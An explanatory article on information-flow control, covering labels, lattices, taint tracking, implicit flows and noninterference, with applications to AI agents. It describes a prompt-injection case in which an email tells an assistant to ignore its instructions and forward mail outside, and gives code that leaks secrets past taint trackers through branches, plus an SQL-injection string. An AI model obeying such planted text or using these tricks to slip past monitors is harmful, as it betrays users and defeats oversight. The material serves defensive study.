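# Information-flow labels at privileged operations, and the implicit flows they miss

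## Labels, sources and the check at a privileged operation

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that deals with what happens to data after a program reads it. The system attaches a *label* to each piece of data that records how much the system trusts the data or who may read it. It carries the labels along as the program computes and checks them against a rule before doing anything with serious consequences. The idea dates from the 1970s, when the standard example was a military computer that had to keep classified files from people without clearance. Researchers have since applied it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses what to do on a user's behalf.

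Access control, the older and more familiar protection, determines who may open a file but does not control what a program does with the contents after reading them. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that an owner who relied on file permissions alone would have to grant access only to programs that never pass the contents on, and permissions provide no way to identify those programs.

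### An assistant that reads email and sends money

Suppose a user asks an assistant that can read their email and transfer money to pay this month's plumbing bill. The assistant reads some emails, then sends the surrounding software a request to transfer 480 euros to an account. The account number is well formed, the amount is plausible, and the user did ask for a payment. But the account number may come from the user's address book, the plumber's real invoice, or a fake invoice emailed by a stranger, and nothing in the request distinguishes these cases. A check just before the payment therefore needs information that the request does not contain: where the account number and amount came from, and what influenced the decision to pay at all.

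*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of an AI agent, the *agent loop*. The software sends the language model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments, but it does not run the tool itself. The software decides whether to carry out the call and, if so, runs it, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A natural place for a check is between the model's request and its execution.

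Each message in the conversation has a role (developer's instructions, user, model, tool result), but before every query the software flattens the whole history into a single string. The body of an email therefore reaches the model in the same string as the user's request. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in data that an agent will read, to change what the agent does. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Training the model to resist or filtering its inputs may stop this particular attack, but neither guarantees protection. Asking users to confirm every action is also unreliable, because they soon confirm without looking.

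Labels record that the email came from outside, whatever it contains, so they work without anyone recognising the attack. They still rely on an assumption about what attackers can reach. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the model can be trusted. Their attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted places and can observe the effects of some tool calls, but cannot directly watch the model's queries and replies.

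### Sources and sinks

A *source* is a place where untrusted or secret data enters the system. A *sink* is an operation at which the system checks labels. A *privileged operation* is a sink whose effect matters, such as paying, deleting, running code or sending data out. In the plumbing case, the mailbox is a source and the transfer is a privileged operation.

An agent's labels start at the tools. In the scheme of Costa and colleagues, a search of a company database returns trusted, confidential data, and a web search returns untrusted, public data. A web search can also have effects that outsiders see, since the site's operator may log the visit, so a single tool can be both a source and a sink. Tools usually return structured records, and the system can label each field separately, with a label on any part applying to everything nested within it. An email tool could mark the arrival time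 as trusted, because the user's own mail server wrote it, and the body as untrusted. The user's request normally starts out as trusted and public.

The labels and the check work only if the code behind them is correct. If the mailbox tool marks a stranger's message as trusted, the check at the payment will let it through. The check also has to be in the right place. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, sets three conditions for this kind of mechanism, which it calls a reference monitor: every access goes through it, nobody without authority can alter it, and one can prove that it enforces the stated policy.

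Making every access go through the monitor is harder than it looks with agents. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that one action by an agent may set off effects across tools, other agents and outside services. They describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, but using the service discloses the records to another party before the assistant emails anyone. Permission to read a document does not include permission to transmit it, so the transfer to the service is also a sink, and a system that checks only the final email misses it.

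### The lattice and the join

The simplest scheme has two labels, *trusted* and *untrusted* for trust or *public* and *secret* for secrecy. Data may move from the more permissive label (trusted or public) to the more restrictive one (untrusted or secret), but not back. For example, a program may copy a trusted account number into a file of untrusted notes, but not an untrusted number into the list of approved payees.

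Programs also combine data. If one adds a trusted call-out fee to an untrusted price, the total is untrusted, because whoever wrote the price had a hand in the total. The *join* is the rule that gives a result its label: out of all the labels at least as restrictive as every input's label, it selects the least restrictive. With the usual symbol, trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted, and public ⊔ secret = secret. A set of labels with an order of this kind, in which any two labels have a join, forms a *lattice*. (Mathematicians also require the opposite operation, the greatest label below two given ones. Checking a tool call does not need it.)

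Denning (1976) introduced this structure in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, deriving it from what it means for information to flow. If the rules let data move from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, they must also let it move from *a* to *c*, because a program can already move it there in two steps. The join of two labels must be at or above both of them. Otherwise, a program that may not copy *a* into *c* could compute `c = a + b` with *b* set to zero, which has the same effect. The join must also be no higher than necessary. If *a* and *b* may each flow into places with *c*'s label, a program can copy both there and multiply them, so a rule against storing the product in *c* would protect nothing.

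Joining labels also reduces the number of comparisons. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) presents a checker for use inside compilers. The checker can join the inputs' labels as it meets them, then compare the result with the destination's label once, instead of comparing each input separately.

A lattice can have many more than two labels. Military classifications form a line from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret, and the join of two levels is the higher one. Denning's other example is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of these categories, and information that mixes medical with financial data may flow only into places whose labels include both. Neither {medical} nor {financial} outranks the other, but they still have a join, {medical, financial}.

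A label can also pair trust with secrecy, as Costa and colleagues do, which yields four labels. Trusted public data is at the bottom and can go anywhere, while untrusted secret data is at the top. An answer that the assistant composes from the company database (trusted, secret) and a web page (untrusted, public) gets the top label, because the database makes it secret and the web page makes it untrusted.

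### Readers and writers

A label can name people instead of levels. Suppose A, B and C are allowed to read document *x*, and B, C and D are allowed to read document *y*. If the assistant pastes *y* after *x*, only B and C are allowed to read the result, because A can't read *y* and D can't read *x*. If the same two sets instead list who may have *written* each document, any of the four people may have contributed to the combined text.

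| | Document x | Document y | x followed by y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read it | A, B, C | B, C, D | B, C |
| Who may have written it | A, B, C | B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

The join takes the intersection of the reader sets, {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}, and the union of the writer sets, {A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}. The operations differ because a label is more restrictive when it lists fewer readers or more possible writers. Intersecting the writer sets would leave A and D off the list of possible writers for the combined text, even though A may have written half of it.

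The check at a sink compares sets. Before the assistant emails the combined document, the software checks that every recipient is in {B, C}, the set of allowed readers. It would block a message to B and D because D is not in the set. Before a payment, it can check that everyone who may have written the account number is on a short list, such as the user and the user's accountant, and refuse the payment if the writer set includes anyone else.

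### Integrity as the mirror of confidentiality

The reader sets protect *confidentiality* by keeping secrets from outsiders, and the writer sets protect *integrity* by keeping untrusted data from influencing trusted actions. As Li, Mao and Zdancewic explain in *Information Integrity Policies*, confidentiality limits who can read data and where it will go, while integrity limits who can write it and where it came from. The strict form of both is noninterference, which requires that secret input have no effect on output outsiders can see, or that tainted input have no effect on trusted output. The same formula expresses both requirements, with "tainted" in place of "secret" for integrity.

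Sabelfeld and Myers credit the observation to Kenneth Biba, whose integrity model is the subject of the 1977 MITRE report. In its strict version, a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and may modify only data no more trustworthy than itself. The report calls this the "dual" of the secrecy policy. The old and new literature order integrity levels in opposite directions. The MITRE report puts high integrity at the top and takes the minimum of two levels, while Costa and colleagues put trusted data at the bottom and take the join. Under both conventions, combined data is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input.

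Biba's model also distinguishes direct threats, such as a knife attack, from indirect ones, such as poison in someone's food. Guarding against a direct threat requires only a rule about who may access the protected object. Guarding against an indirect one requires knowing, at each access, where the information originated and what path it took. Prompt injection is an indirect threat because the attacker never calls the payment tool. The assistant, which is authorized to call it, does so after reading the attacker's text.

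Integrity does not mirror confidentiality exactly. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a computer can damage integrity with no outsider involved, by computing wrongly. If the model misreads a genuine invoice and asks to pay 4,800 euros instead of 480, the payment is a mistake even if every input was trusted. A "trusted" label on an argument describes its history, not whether it is correct. Li and colleagues accordingly regard integrity by labels alone as weaker than what people need in practice.

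### Two ways for information to move

So far the examples have mostly moved data by copying it or computing with it. Here is the plainest case, with *x* untrusted and equal to either 0 or 1:

```
y = x
```

Information passes from *x* to *y* because the program hands the value over. This is an *explicit flow*, and the join deals with it easily: *y* receives the label of *x*. Now compare a program that never copies *x* anywhere:

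```
y = 0
if x then y = 1
```

The program sets *y* to 1 when *x* is 1 and skips the assignment when *x* is 0, leaving *y* at 0. Either way, *y* ends up equal to *x*, as it did after the copy. This is called an *implicit flow* because information moves through a value's effect on which actions the program takes or skips.

The labels differ, though. Constants written into a program normally get the lowest label because, as Denning and Denning explain, a number such as 99 carries no information about any other piece of data. A system that derives labels only from the values it copies and computes with will therefore mark *y* as trusted in the branching program, since *y* receives only constants, a 0 and perhaps a 1. The label doesn't show that an attacker who controls *x* also has complete control of *y*.

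Denning stressed that information moves whether or not the program executes the assignment, since an unchanged *y* is also evidence about *x*. Watching the branch only when it runs therefore does not help. The usual fix is to label the program's current position as well as its data. The label on the position is called the pc label.

In a payment program the same pattern might look like this:

```
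if "final notice" in email_body:
    pay(landlord_account, 900)
```

The account number comes from the user's address book, and the user fixed the amount when setting up the rule. Both arguments are correctly labeled trusted because neither contains any text from the email. Yet anyone who can send the user an email containing those two words can trigger the payment. If the email's content also determined which of two saved payees to pay, both account numbers would still be trusted, but the sender would be able to choose the recipient.

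The amount of information that passes is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that lets a source answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release outside the organisation. That single bit determines whether confidential data leaves the organisation.

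## Taint tracking through data copies, and when it is enough

Explicit flows take little work to track. A tracker keeps a label beside each value while the program runs, updates it whenever the program copies the value or computes with it, and ignores branches. This technique is called *taint tracking*, and it usually has only two labels, *tainted* and *clean*. Tainted means untrusted when the goal is integrity and secret when the goal is confidentiality. In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues call taint tracking a striking success in computer security, but add that hardly anyone had worked out which security property the many tools in use enforce.

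### From a web form to a database query

For example, a web page might let visitors list past orders by entering a customer name and a page number. The form is the source and the database is the sink.

```
1  name  = form["name"]
2  page  = form["page"]
3  start = (number(page) - 1) * 20
4  query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
5  query = query + " LIMIT 20 OFFSET " + text(start)
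6  database.run(query)
```

| Line | Operation | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read from the form | `name` is tainted |
| 2 | Read from the form | `page` is tainted |
| 3 | Arithmetic on `page` and two constants | `start` is tainted |
| 4 | Constant text combined with `name` | `query` is tainted |
| 5 | More text appended, including `start` | `query` stays tainted |
| 6 | Check at the sink | The tracker refuses the query |

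If the visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1` as the name, the quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Because `'1'='1'` is always true, the condition matches every order in the table, and the database returns other customers' orders. The tracker stops this attack, called *SQL injection*, without examining the text, because the command contains characters that came from the form.

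For an assignment `x = e`, Schoepe and colleagues write the propagation rule as τ(x) ← τ(e), where τ(e) is the join of the labels of the variables in *e*. The new label replaces the old one, and constants carry no taint, so a later line `name = "guest"` would make `name` clean again. Branching does not change any labels. The tracker halts the program before it outputs a tainted expression.

The rule depends only on which variables appear in an expression, not on its value. *Neutaint* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of `s = a + b` followed by `t = s - b`. Each step is labeled correctly by itself, but the tracker records *b* as an influence on *t* even though *t* always equals *a*. Multiplying by a number that is always zero causes the same mistake. These errors, called *overtaint*, build up over long computations. The opposite error, *undertaint*, occurs when the tracker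 has no rule for an operation or a wrong one. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) mentions several complicated processor instructions that lose the label unless a tracker treats them specially.

### Clearing a label

The order page has to query the database using form data, so the programmer needs a way to make that data clean. A *sanitiser* is a function that makes a value safe for a particular use, and the tracker labels its output clean. The programmer could insert `name = escape(name)` after line 1, where `escape` doubles every quotation mark. SQL databases read a doubled mark as part of the text instead of its end. But the query would still be tainted, because `start` also came from the form. That taint is harmless because `number` accepts only numbers, and a number cannot add a condition to the command. The programmer therefore has to declare `number` a sanitiser too.

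The tracker now allows line 6. The sanitisers have stopped the visitor's text from acting as a command, but the visitor still decides which customer's orders the database returns. The sanitisers' protection also depends on the sink. Doubling quotation marks does not protect a command shell, but a tracker with a single clean label would let `name` through there too.

Perl leaves the choice of sanitiser to the programmer. In its taint mode, a program cannot use outside input in a command that starts a shell or modifies files, directories or processes. To clear a value, the programmer matches it against a pattern and extracts the part that matched. According to Perl's security manual, Perl treats the extracted text as safe whatever the pattern was, so a pattern that matches any text will untaint anything. The manual advises programmers to list the characters they accept, because a list of forbidden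 ones is likely to miss some.

Data can also become clean without a pattern. A Perl hash is a table that stores values under text keys, and Perl never treats those keys as tainted. A program that stores a tainted string as a key and reads it back therefore gets a clean copy. According to Ubuntu's *perlsec*, support for taint checks slows every Perl program, even those that don't use taint mode, and since version 5.18 people who build Perl themselves can leave it out.

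Schoepe and colleagues model sanitising as a deliberate release of information (for untrusted data, the counterpart is endorsement). In their example, a server logs login requests. To avoid exposing the password, the program removes it from the request and declares the rest public before writing that to the log. Their extended property allows an observer to learn something from the declaration but nothing further from the log entry, which only repeats what the program has already released. The property does not establish that the sanitising function removed the password, so if the function is faulty, the program releases the password at the declaration and still satisfies the property.

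### A clean value that tainted data chose

Table lookups are harder to label:

```
y = table[x]
```

Suppose a program uses *x* to look up an entry in a table and copies that entry to *y*. If *x* is tainted and every entry is clean, a tracker that labels *y* by the entry alone marks it clean, even though *x* determined which entry was copied. This misses flows that matter. For example, many programs convert text to upper case by looking up each character in a table. A tainted "a" selects a clean "A", punctuation maps to a clean copy of itself, and the whole converted text is labeled clean. The injection attack on the order page would still work in upper case, and the tracker would miss it.

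The alternative is to join the label of the index with the label of the table. TaintDroid, the tracker that Enck and colleagues built for Android phones, does this. It follows personal data such as location and contacts to the network, and logs what leaves the phone without blocking it. Next to each variable it stores a 32-bit tag, with one bit for each kind of data, so the join of two tags is a set union. Its rule for reading an array is

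τ(y) ← τ(table[·]) ∪ τ(x)

This catches the case conversion, but it also taints harmless results. If a shop looks up a price by the product number the visitor selected, the price is tainted even though the visitor could choose only from the shop's own list. The programmer then needs another sanitiser, which also has to be correct.

The index rule alone does not catch every lookup. Java programs sometimes need to wrap a number in an object. For numbers from −128 to 127, Android's library takes a ready-made object from a table of 256. If the tainted number is 1, the index rule taints the *reference* to the object, but the 1 stored inside it is the library's own constant, with an empty tag. Unwrapping the object would return an untainted 1. To prevent this, whenever a program reads a field of an object, TaintDroid adds the reference's tag to the tag of the value read.

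In machine code, every read from memory is a lookup with the address as the index, so Schoepe and colleagues' rule for loading from memory joins the label of the address with the label of the contents. Under this rule, one mistaken label can spread widely. If the stack pointer, the register that holds the address of the program's current working data, is tainted by mistake, every value the program reads through it becomes tainted too. Enck and colleagues cite this kind of spread as a reason to track Java variables instead of processor instructions.

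TaintDroid has a smaller version of the same problem because it keeps only one tag per array. If a program stores a clean value in position 0 and a tainted one in position 1, reading position 0 returns a tainted value. Messages between apps also carry a single tag, which worked well except for the IMSI, the number that identifies a phone's subscriber. The IMSI includes country and network codes that Android uses as settings when it communicates other data, so tainting the whole number tainted everything in the same message, and the taint spread from there. Tagging individual bytes avoids this but takes longer. In a test of two apps exchanging messages, single tags made the exchange about 35 to 230 percent slower than on unmodified Android, depending on message size, and byte-level tags made it 50 to 475 percent slower.

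### Explicit secrecy

We can define what this kind of tracker guarantees by describing what one run of a program did to the data, leaving out the tests that selected the path. The description is a function *g* that takes a state (the contents of all the variables) and returns the state after those steps. For `y = x`, *g* copies *x* into *y*. The branching program from the previous section, `y = 0` followed by `if x then y = 1`, has two possible functions. If *x* was 1 in that run, *g* sets *y* to 1 whatever state it receives, and if *x* was 0, it sets *y* to 0.

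Write *d₁* =<sub>L</sub> *d₂* for two states that agree on all public data. In the formulation of Costa and colleagues, a program satisfies *explicit secrecy* if the following holds for every starting state *d₁*, every path function *g* of a run from *d₁*, and every other state *d₂*:

if *d₁* =<sub>L</sub> *d₂*, then *g*(*d₁*) =<sub>L</sub> *g*(*d₂*)

Let *x* be secret and *y* public. The copying program fails, because two states that differ only in *x* end up with different values in *y*. The branching program passes, because each of its functions writes the same constant whatever *x* is. The definition applies *g* to *d₂* even if a run from *d₂* would have taken the other branch, so it ignores what an observer could learn from which branch ran. For integrity, the same definition works with "trusted" in place of "public".

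Under this definition, the tracker has to include the label of the index in a lookup, because the value that `y = table[x]` puts in *y* depends on *x* without any branch. Yet `if x == 0 then y = a else y = b` satisfies explicit secrecy, although it does the same thing as a two-entry table, so the result depends on how the programmer wrote the choice. C's conditional expression, `x ? a : b`, could count as either data or control. Schoepe and colleagues leave such decisions to whoever defines the language. Counting everything as control lets every program pass, while counting everything as data turns the property into a form of noninterference, which forbids implicit flows too.

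Definitions of explicit secrecy can also differ in which states they compare. In `if p == 0 then out = p * h`, *p* and *out* are public and *h* is secret. The program writes only zero, but most trackers would taint *out* because *h* appears in the product. Schoepe and colleagues also apply the path function to states in which *p* is not zero, so their definition rejects the program, as most trackers would. The formula above accepts it because it compares only states that agree with the actual starting state on *p*, where the product is always zero. Both definitions reject `if h == 0 then out = h else out = 0` because one path copies the secret, even though this program also writes only zero and leaks nothing.

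An older definition, Volpano's *weak secrecy*, is based on the program's text. It requires that the assignments and outputs executed in a run, listed in order without the tests, leak nothing when treated as a program of their own. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) explains explicit secrecy in the same way. Schoepe and colleagues proved that the two properties coincide for a simple language with assignments, branches and loops. They replaced the lists of statements with functions because a machine-code program can read its own instructions as data. Removing the branches from such a program changes what it reads, so the shortened program may leak something the original does not.

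Weak secrecy fits Denning and Denning's observation, made decades earlier, that an explicit flow of *x* occurs when "the operations generating it are independent of the value of x". The program `y = x` performs the same assignment for every *x*, whereas in the branching program *x* determines which assignments run. Chaudhuri (2010) connects the two accounts in *Liberalizing Dependency*. Once the tests are gone, no value can affect which operations run, so any remaining flow must be explicit.

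Volpano's *Safety versus Secrecy* (1999) gives a reason to want a property weaker than full secrecy. For some properties of individual runs, a monitor can catch every violation without false alarms, but no such monitor exists for full secrecy, which compares different runs. A taint tracker needs only one run, and Schoepe and colleagues proved that its basic rules are sound, meaning that if the tracker doesn't halt a run, the program satisfies explicit secrecy for that run's starting state. They proved this for a simplified version of the rules in Perl and Ruby, and separately for machine code.

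Actual tools do not always follow those rules. Some of Android's comparison instructions compare two numbers and return −1, 0 or 1, and TaintDroid, as Enck and colleagues describe it, gives that result an empty tag. An app could compare a secret with a constant and send the result to the network, violating explicit secrecy without any branch, and TaintDroid would report nothing. Costa and colleagues list TaintDroid among the systems that adopted explicit secrecy, but this rule does not enforce it. Hardware trackers also ignore implicit flows and often miss some explicit ones, according to *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (2015).

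### The case for stopping at explicit flows

Chaudhuri argues that explicit flows deserve attention on their own. One case is code that the attacker does not fully control, where attacks through implicit flows are often complicated and seem to be rare. TaintDroid shows how much a tracker can find by following copies alone. Enck and colleagues ran 30 popular apps in 2010 and found that 15 sent the user's location to advertising servers and that 20 in all handled personal data suspiciously. When they repeated the study in 2012 with the 20 apps that still existed, the proportion was similar. TaintDroid would not have detected implicit leaks, so these results don't show that such leaks are rare.

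If the attacker writes the program, avoiding the tracker is easy:

```
copy = ""
for bit in secret:
    if bit == 1 then copy = copy + "1"
    else copy = copy + "0"
send(copy)
```

The program sends the entire secret, but `copy` consists only of constants, so it is clean. Enck and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious app can evade TaintDroid through implicit flows. This matters because TaintDroid is designed to monitor apps the user does not trust. They argue that code like this is itself a sign of bad intent, and that analyzing the program's text might detect it. That would help an app store that examines programs before publishing them, but it requires a second tool.

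The condition about hostile code applies only to the code that the guarantee relies on. Other programs on the same machine may be hostile. *A Type System for Data-Flow Integrity on Windows Vista* (Chaudhuri, Naldurg and Rajamani, 2008) studies an operating system that gives every process and file an integrity label. A process can read files with lower labels than its own, but it cannot write to files with higher ones. When it runs a program file with a lower label, the system lowers the process's label to match. Suppose a user's browser, running at Low, saves a virus as `setup.exe`. If an administrator runs the file directly, it runs at Low and cannot change the user's documents. But if the administrator first raises the file's label to High, the virus can erase the user's home directory.

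Every attack of this sort needs the help of a trusted process, so it is enough to check the trusted code. The paper presents a checker that examines this code before it runs and guarantees *data-flow integrity*, which means that an object trusted at some level never contains a value that came from a lower level. The guarantee holds whatever untrusted programs are running, partly because Vista's own access checks stop untrusted processes from writing to trusted files directly. The checker ignores the condition in `if condition then a else b` and analyses *a* and *b* as though both ran side by side. It therefore covers the values that either branch might write, but not who influenced the choice between them. Data-flow integrity would still hold if a trusted program read one word from an untrusted file and used it to choose which of two configurations written by the administrator to install.

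The argument for tracking explicit flows also assumes that the attacker needs to supply *content*. This is true of SQL injection, which works only if the visitor's own characters reach the command. Chaudhuri adds that explicit flaws attract attackers because one method of exploiting them works for any value. The assumption about content fails when the attacker needs only to trigger an action or choose among clean values, as with the landlord payment in the previous section.

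Perl's taint mode has a more serious gap of this kind. When a program calls a function whose name is stored in a variable, Perl does not check whether the name is tainted. The manual warns that outsiders may then be able to call functions the programmer never meant to expose, including one that runs arbitrary commands.

Finally, Chaudhuri argues that run-time checks create implicit flows. Access control, error handling and sanitisers that reject bad input all make what a program does next depend on the data they test. A tracker that flagged all such flows would flag the checks that keep a system safe. In the login example of Schoepe and colleagues, the server returns sensitive data if the password is correct and "access denied" if it is not. The reply depends on the password only through the test, so explicit secrecy permits it.

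Whether an implicit flow is harmless depends on the context of the check. A failed login reveals only that one guess was wrong, but an attacker with unlimited attempts can keep guessing until one works, so the protection comes from a limit on attempts, which the labels do not describe. For integrity, it matters whether the data being tested *should* be able to decide the outcome. A taint tracker treats a password check and a search for "final notice" in a stranger's email alike, although a correct password should open an account and those words should not authorise a payment.

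A system can make this choice separately for different data. Chaudhuri proposes an operation called *weaken*, which lowers the protection of particular data so that it covers only explicit flows instead of all flows. A programmer could weaken the stored password so that the login test may reveal whether a guess matches, while the checker still rejects a function that returns the password itself. The program's type records which levels of data it has weakened, and the full guarantee still holds for levels that the weakening does not affect.

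## How a branch carries information past the labels

A hostile app can evade TaintDroid by copying a secret bit by bit, and this works on numbers too. Let *x* be a secret number from 0 to 255, which takes eight binary digits. The program below reads the digits from left to right and adds a constant to *y* whenever it finds a 1.

```
y = 0
for p in [128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1]:
    if x has a 1 in the place worth p then y = y + p
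```

If *x* is 173, or 10101101 in binary, the run goes like this:

| p | Digit of x | What the program does | y afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | adds 128 | 128 |
| 64 | 0 | nothing | 128 |
| 32 | 1 | adds 32 | 160 |
| 16 | 0 | nothing | 160 |
| 8 | 1 | adds 8 | 168 |
| 4 | 1 | adds 4 | 172 |
| 2 | 0 | nothing | 172 |
| 1 | 1 | adds 1 | 173 |

Every addition uses only constants from the program, so *y* stays clean even though it ends up equal to *x*. Examining the additions one at a time would not help either, because adding 32 to a number reveals nothing by itself, and the secret is encoded in which five of the eight additions ran.

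The method is also fast. It needs one test per bit, so a 128-bit encryption key takes 128 tests.

### Counting an attacker's influence

For integrity, the danger is that untrusted data picks the action. Suppose a company's server runs this script whenever a customer files a support ticket:

```
if ticket == "slow" then restart_server()
else if ticket == "full" then delete_old_logs()
else if ticket == "broken" then restore_last_backup()
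else notify_administrator()
```

The administrator wrote all four commands, so a tracker finds only trusted ones, but whoever files the ticket decides which one runs.

We can measure that influence in bits. A choice among *n* options carries log₂ *n* bits, so each ticket gives the customer log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Doing nothing also counts as an option, so in the earlier landlord example, the sender of the email chose between a payment and no payment, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. By comparison, a customer who could write the command freely would have about 8 bits per character.

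The bits add up over repeated decisions. Ten tickets give the customer up to 20 bits, enough to pick any of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of commands. Some sequences do damage that no single command does. For example, restoring last night's backup erases today's orders, and deleting the logs afterwards may remove the evidence.

A program can reveal information through the number of times it repeats a single action. *FlowDroid Now Supports Implicit Flows* (Eric, 2013), a post about a tool that scans Android apps for leaks, gives the example of an app that sends the word "hello" 123 times. Anyone who counts the messages learns the number 123, even though the app never sent it.

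### The branch that does not run

An obvious fix is to add the pc label, the label on the program's current position. Inside `if x`, the pc label is secret, and the tracker joins it to the label of every value assigned there.

Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues (2014) show in *Information Flow Control in WebKit's JavaScript Bytecode* why this is not enough for the short program from the first section, `y = 0` followed by `if x then y = 1`. If *x* is 1, *y* ends as a 1 with a secret label. If *x* is 0, the program skips the assignment, and *y* remains a 0 and keeps its public label. An observer who sees whether *y* is public or secret therefore knows the value of *x*.

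Adding a second variable removes even the difference in labels:

```
t = 0
y = 0
if x then t = 1
if t == 0 then y = 1
```

| | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| t after the first test | 0, public | 1, secret |
| Second test | true, on public data | false, on secret data |
| y at the end | 1, public | 0, public |

Now *y* is public in both runs and always the opposite of *x*. The tracker followed the rule in labeling every assignment that ran. But in each run, the information passed through the assignment that the program skipped, so the tracker had nothing to label.

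The leak doesn't even need an assignment inside the `if`. Bichhawat and colleagues give an example along these lines:

```
y = 1
while true:
    if x then break
    y = 0
    break
```

When *x* is 1, the program leaves the loop immediately and *y* remains 1. Otherwise it sets *y* to 0 before leaving. The `if` contains only a jump, but that jump determines whether the program reaches the line after the `if`. A tool that looks for the effects of a test only in the indented lines below it will miss the effect on *y*. Bichhawat and colleagues worked with bytecode, the low-level instructions into which the browser engine translates JavaScript. The problem is severe there because all control flow except function calls consists of unstructured jumps like this one.

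### Noninterference

Instead of listing the routes information might take, one can specify what an observer must not be able to notice. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, did this for a computer that several people share. Take any sequence of commands *w* that the users might enter, and note what user *u* sees at the end. Then delete every command that came from some group *G*, run the rest, and look at *u*'s screen again. The group does not interfere with *u* if the two screens match for every possible sequence:

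out<sub>u</sub>(*w*) = out<sub>u</sub>(*w* without *G*'s commands)

This property, *noninterference*, is strict. Goguen and Meseguer consider the commands that create, write, modify or delete a particular file. If these commands do not interfere with *u* and the file did not exist at the start, the computer must always tell *u* that there is no such file, even after somebody has created it. A reply of "access denied" would violate noninterference because it would reveal that the file exists.

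Later work usually applies the idea to a single program and changes the secret data instead of deleting commands. Two states with *d₁* =<sub>L</sub> *d₂*, that is, with the same public data, are *low-equivalent*, "low" being the public end of the lattice. Write *P*(*d*) for the state in which program *P* finishes when it starts from *d*. The program satisfies noninterference if, for every pair of starting states,

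if *d₁* =<sub>L</sub> *d₂*, then *P*(*d₁*) =<sub>L</sub> *P*(*d₂*)

The bit-copying loop violates noninterference. If it runs once with *x* = 173 and once with *x* = 12, the two starting states are low-equivalent because only the secret *x* differs. But the public variable *y* ends as 173 in the first run and 12 in the second.

The same loop satisfies explicit secrecy. The path function for the first run adds 128, 32, 8, 4 and 1 whatever state it receives, so it leaves 173 in *y* even when *x* is 12. Under noninterference, the second state follows its own path through the program, and the leak appears as soon as the two paths diverge.

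For integrity, =<sub>L</sub> compares the *trusted* data instead. If the list of commands that the support script has run counts as trusted data, the script fails, because "slow" and "broken" produce different lists.

*WANILLA* (Scherer, Blaabjerg and colleagues, 2025) uses one formula for both purposes in a checker for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that run in browsers and elsewhere. Its integrity example is a game on an eight-by-eight board. Before the program writes a player's move to the board, it checks that both coordinates are below 8 but not that they are at least 0. A move with a negative coordinate can therefore land outside the board and overwrite trusted text, which the program later passes to a privileged function. Two runs that differ only in the player's moves can then call that function with different text, so the program fails noninterference.

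Some programs that look suspicious also satisfy noninterference. `if x then y = 1 else y = 1` tests the secret *x* before setting the public variable *y*, but *y* is 1 either way. In another example from Scherer and colleagues, a routine checks whether a message contains a secret session number. If it does, the routine uses the number and then overwrites it with zeros before calling an untrusted logging function. If the message had no session number, those bytes were already zero. The logger receives zeros in every case, which reveal nothing about the session, although the routine branched on whether the number was present.

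### Why one run cannot settle it

Suppose a monitor records every step that a program takes, and the record reads: "tested *x*, found it true, set *y* to 1." Either of these programs could have produced it:

```
A:  if x then y = 1 else y = 1
B:  if x then y = 1 else y = 0
```

Program A satisfies noninterference and program B does not. The monitor cannot distinguish them by analyzing the record further, because they differ only in what would have happened if *x* had been false.

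Scherer and colleagues call noninterference a *hyperproperty*, a property that relates several runs of a program. The more familiar *safety properties* forbid particular events, such as writing to a protected file, so a single run containing the event shows a violation. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the same distinction, explaining that one cannot express security properties by simply outlawing certain behaviours.

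Proving that a program satisfies noninterference requires covering every pair of runs, although a single pair can prove a violation. For the 8-bit secret, one could run the program 256 times from the same public data and compare the results. A 128-bit key would need 2¹²⁸ runs. A tool must therefore reason about the program's text or apply a rule stricter than noninterference, which means rejecting some harmless programs such as A.

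A taint tracker avoids this difficulty because explicit secrecy depends only on the steps the program actually runs, not on what the branch not taken contains.

### Programs that hang, crash or take longer

The formula for noninterference assumes that the program finishes. Some programs don't:

```
while x > 0 do nothing
```

This one finishes immediately if *x* is 0 and runs forever if *x* is 5. Many definitions handle such programs by comparing only pairs of runs that both finish. This version is called *termination-insensitive noninterference*, and Chong points out in a lecture on information flow that it accepts the loop. But an observer who notices that the program has hung still learns that *x* is greater than 0.

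The usual defence was that the observer learns at most one bit, because a program either finishes or does not. Stricter rules are also inconvenient because they require either a difficult proof that loops end or a ban on loops whose conditions depend on secrets.

The one-bit limit fails once a program can produce output while it is running, as Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, demonstrate with a program like this:

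```
for i = 0 to 255:
    output(i)
    if i == x then loop forever
```

If *x* is 173, the program prints the numbers from 0 to 173 and then stops printing, so the last number is the secret. Three checkers in use at the time, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, accepted programs of this kind because the output was outside the branch on *x* and the branch itself assigned nothing.

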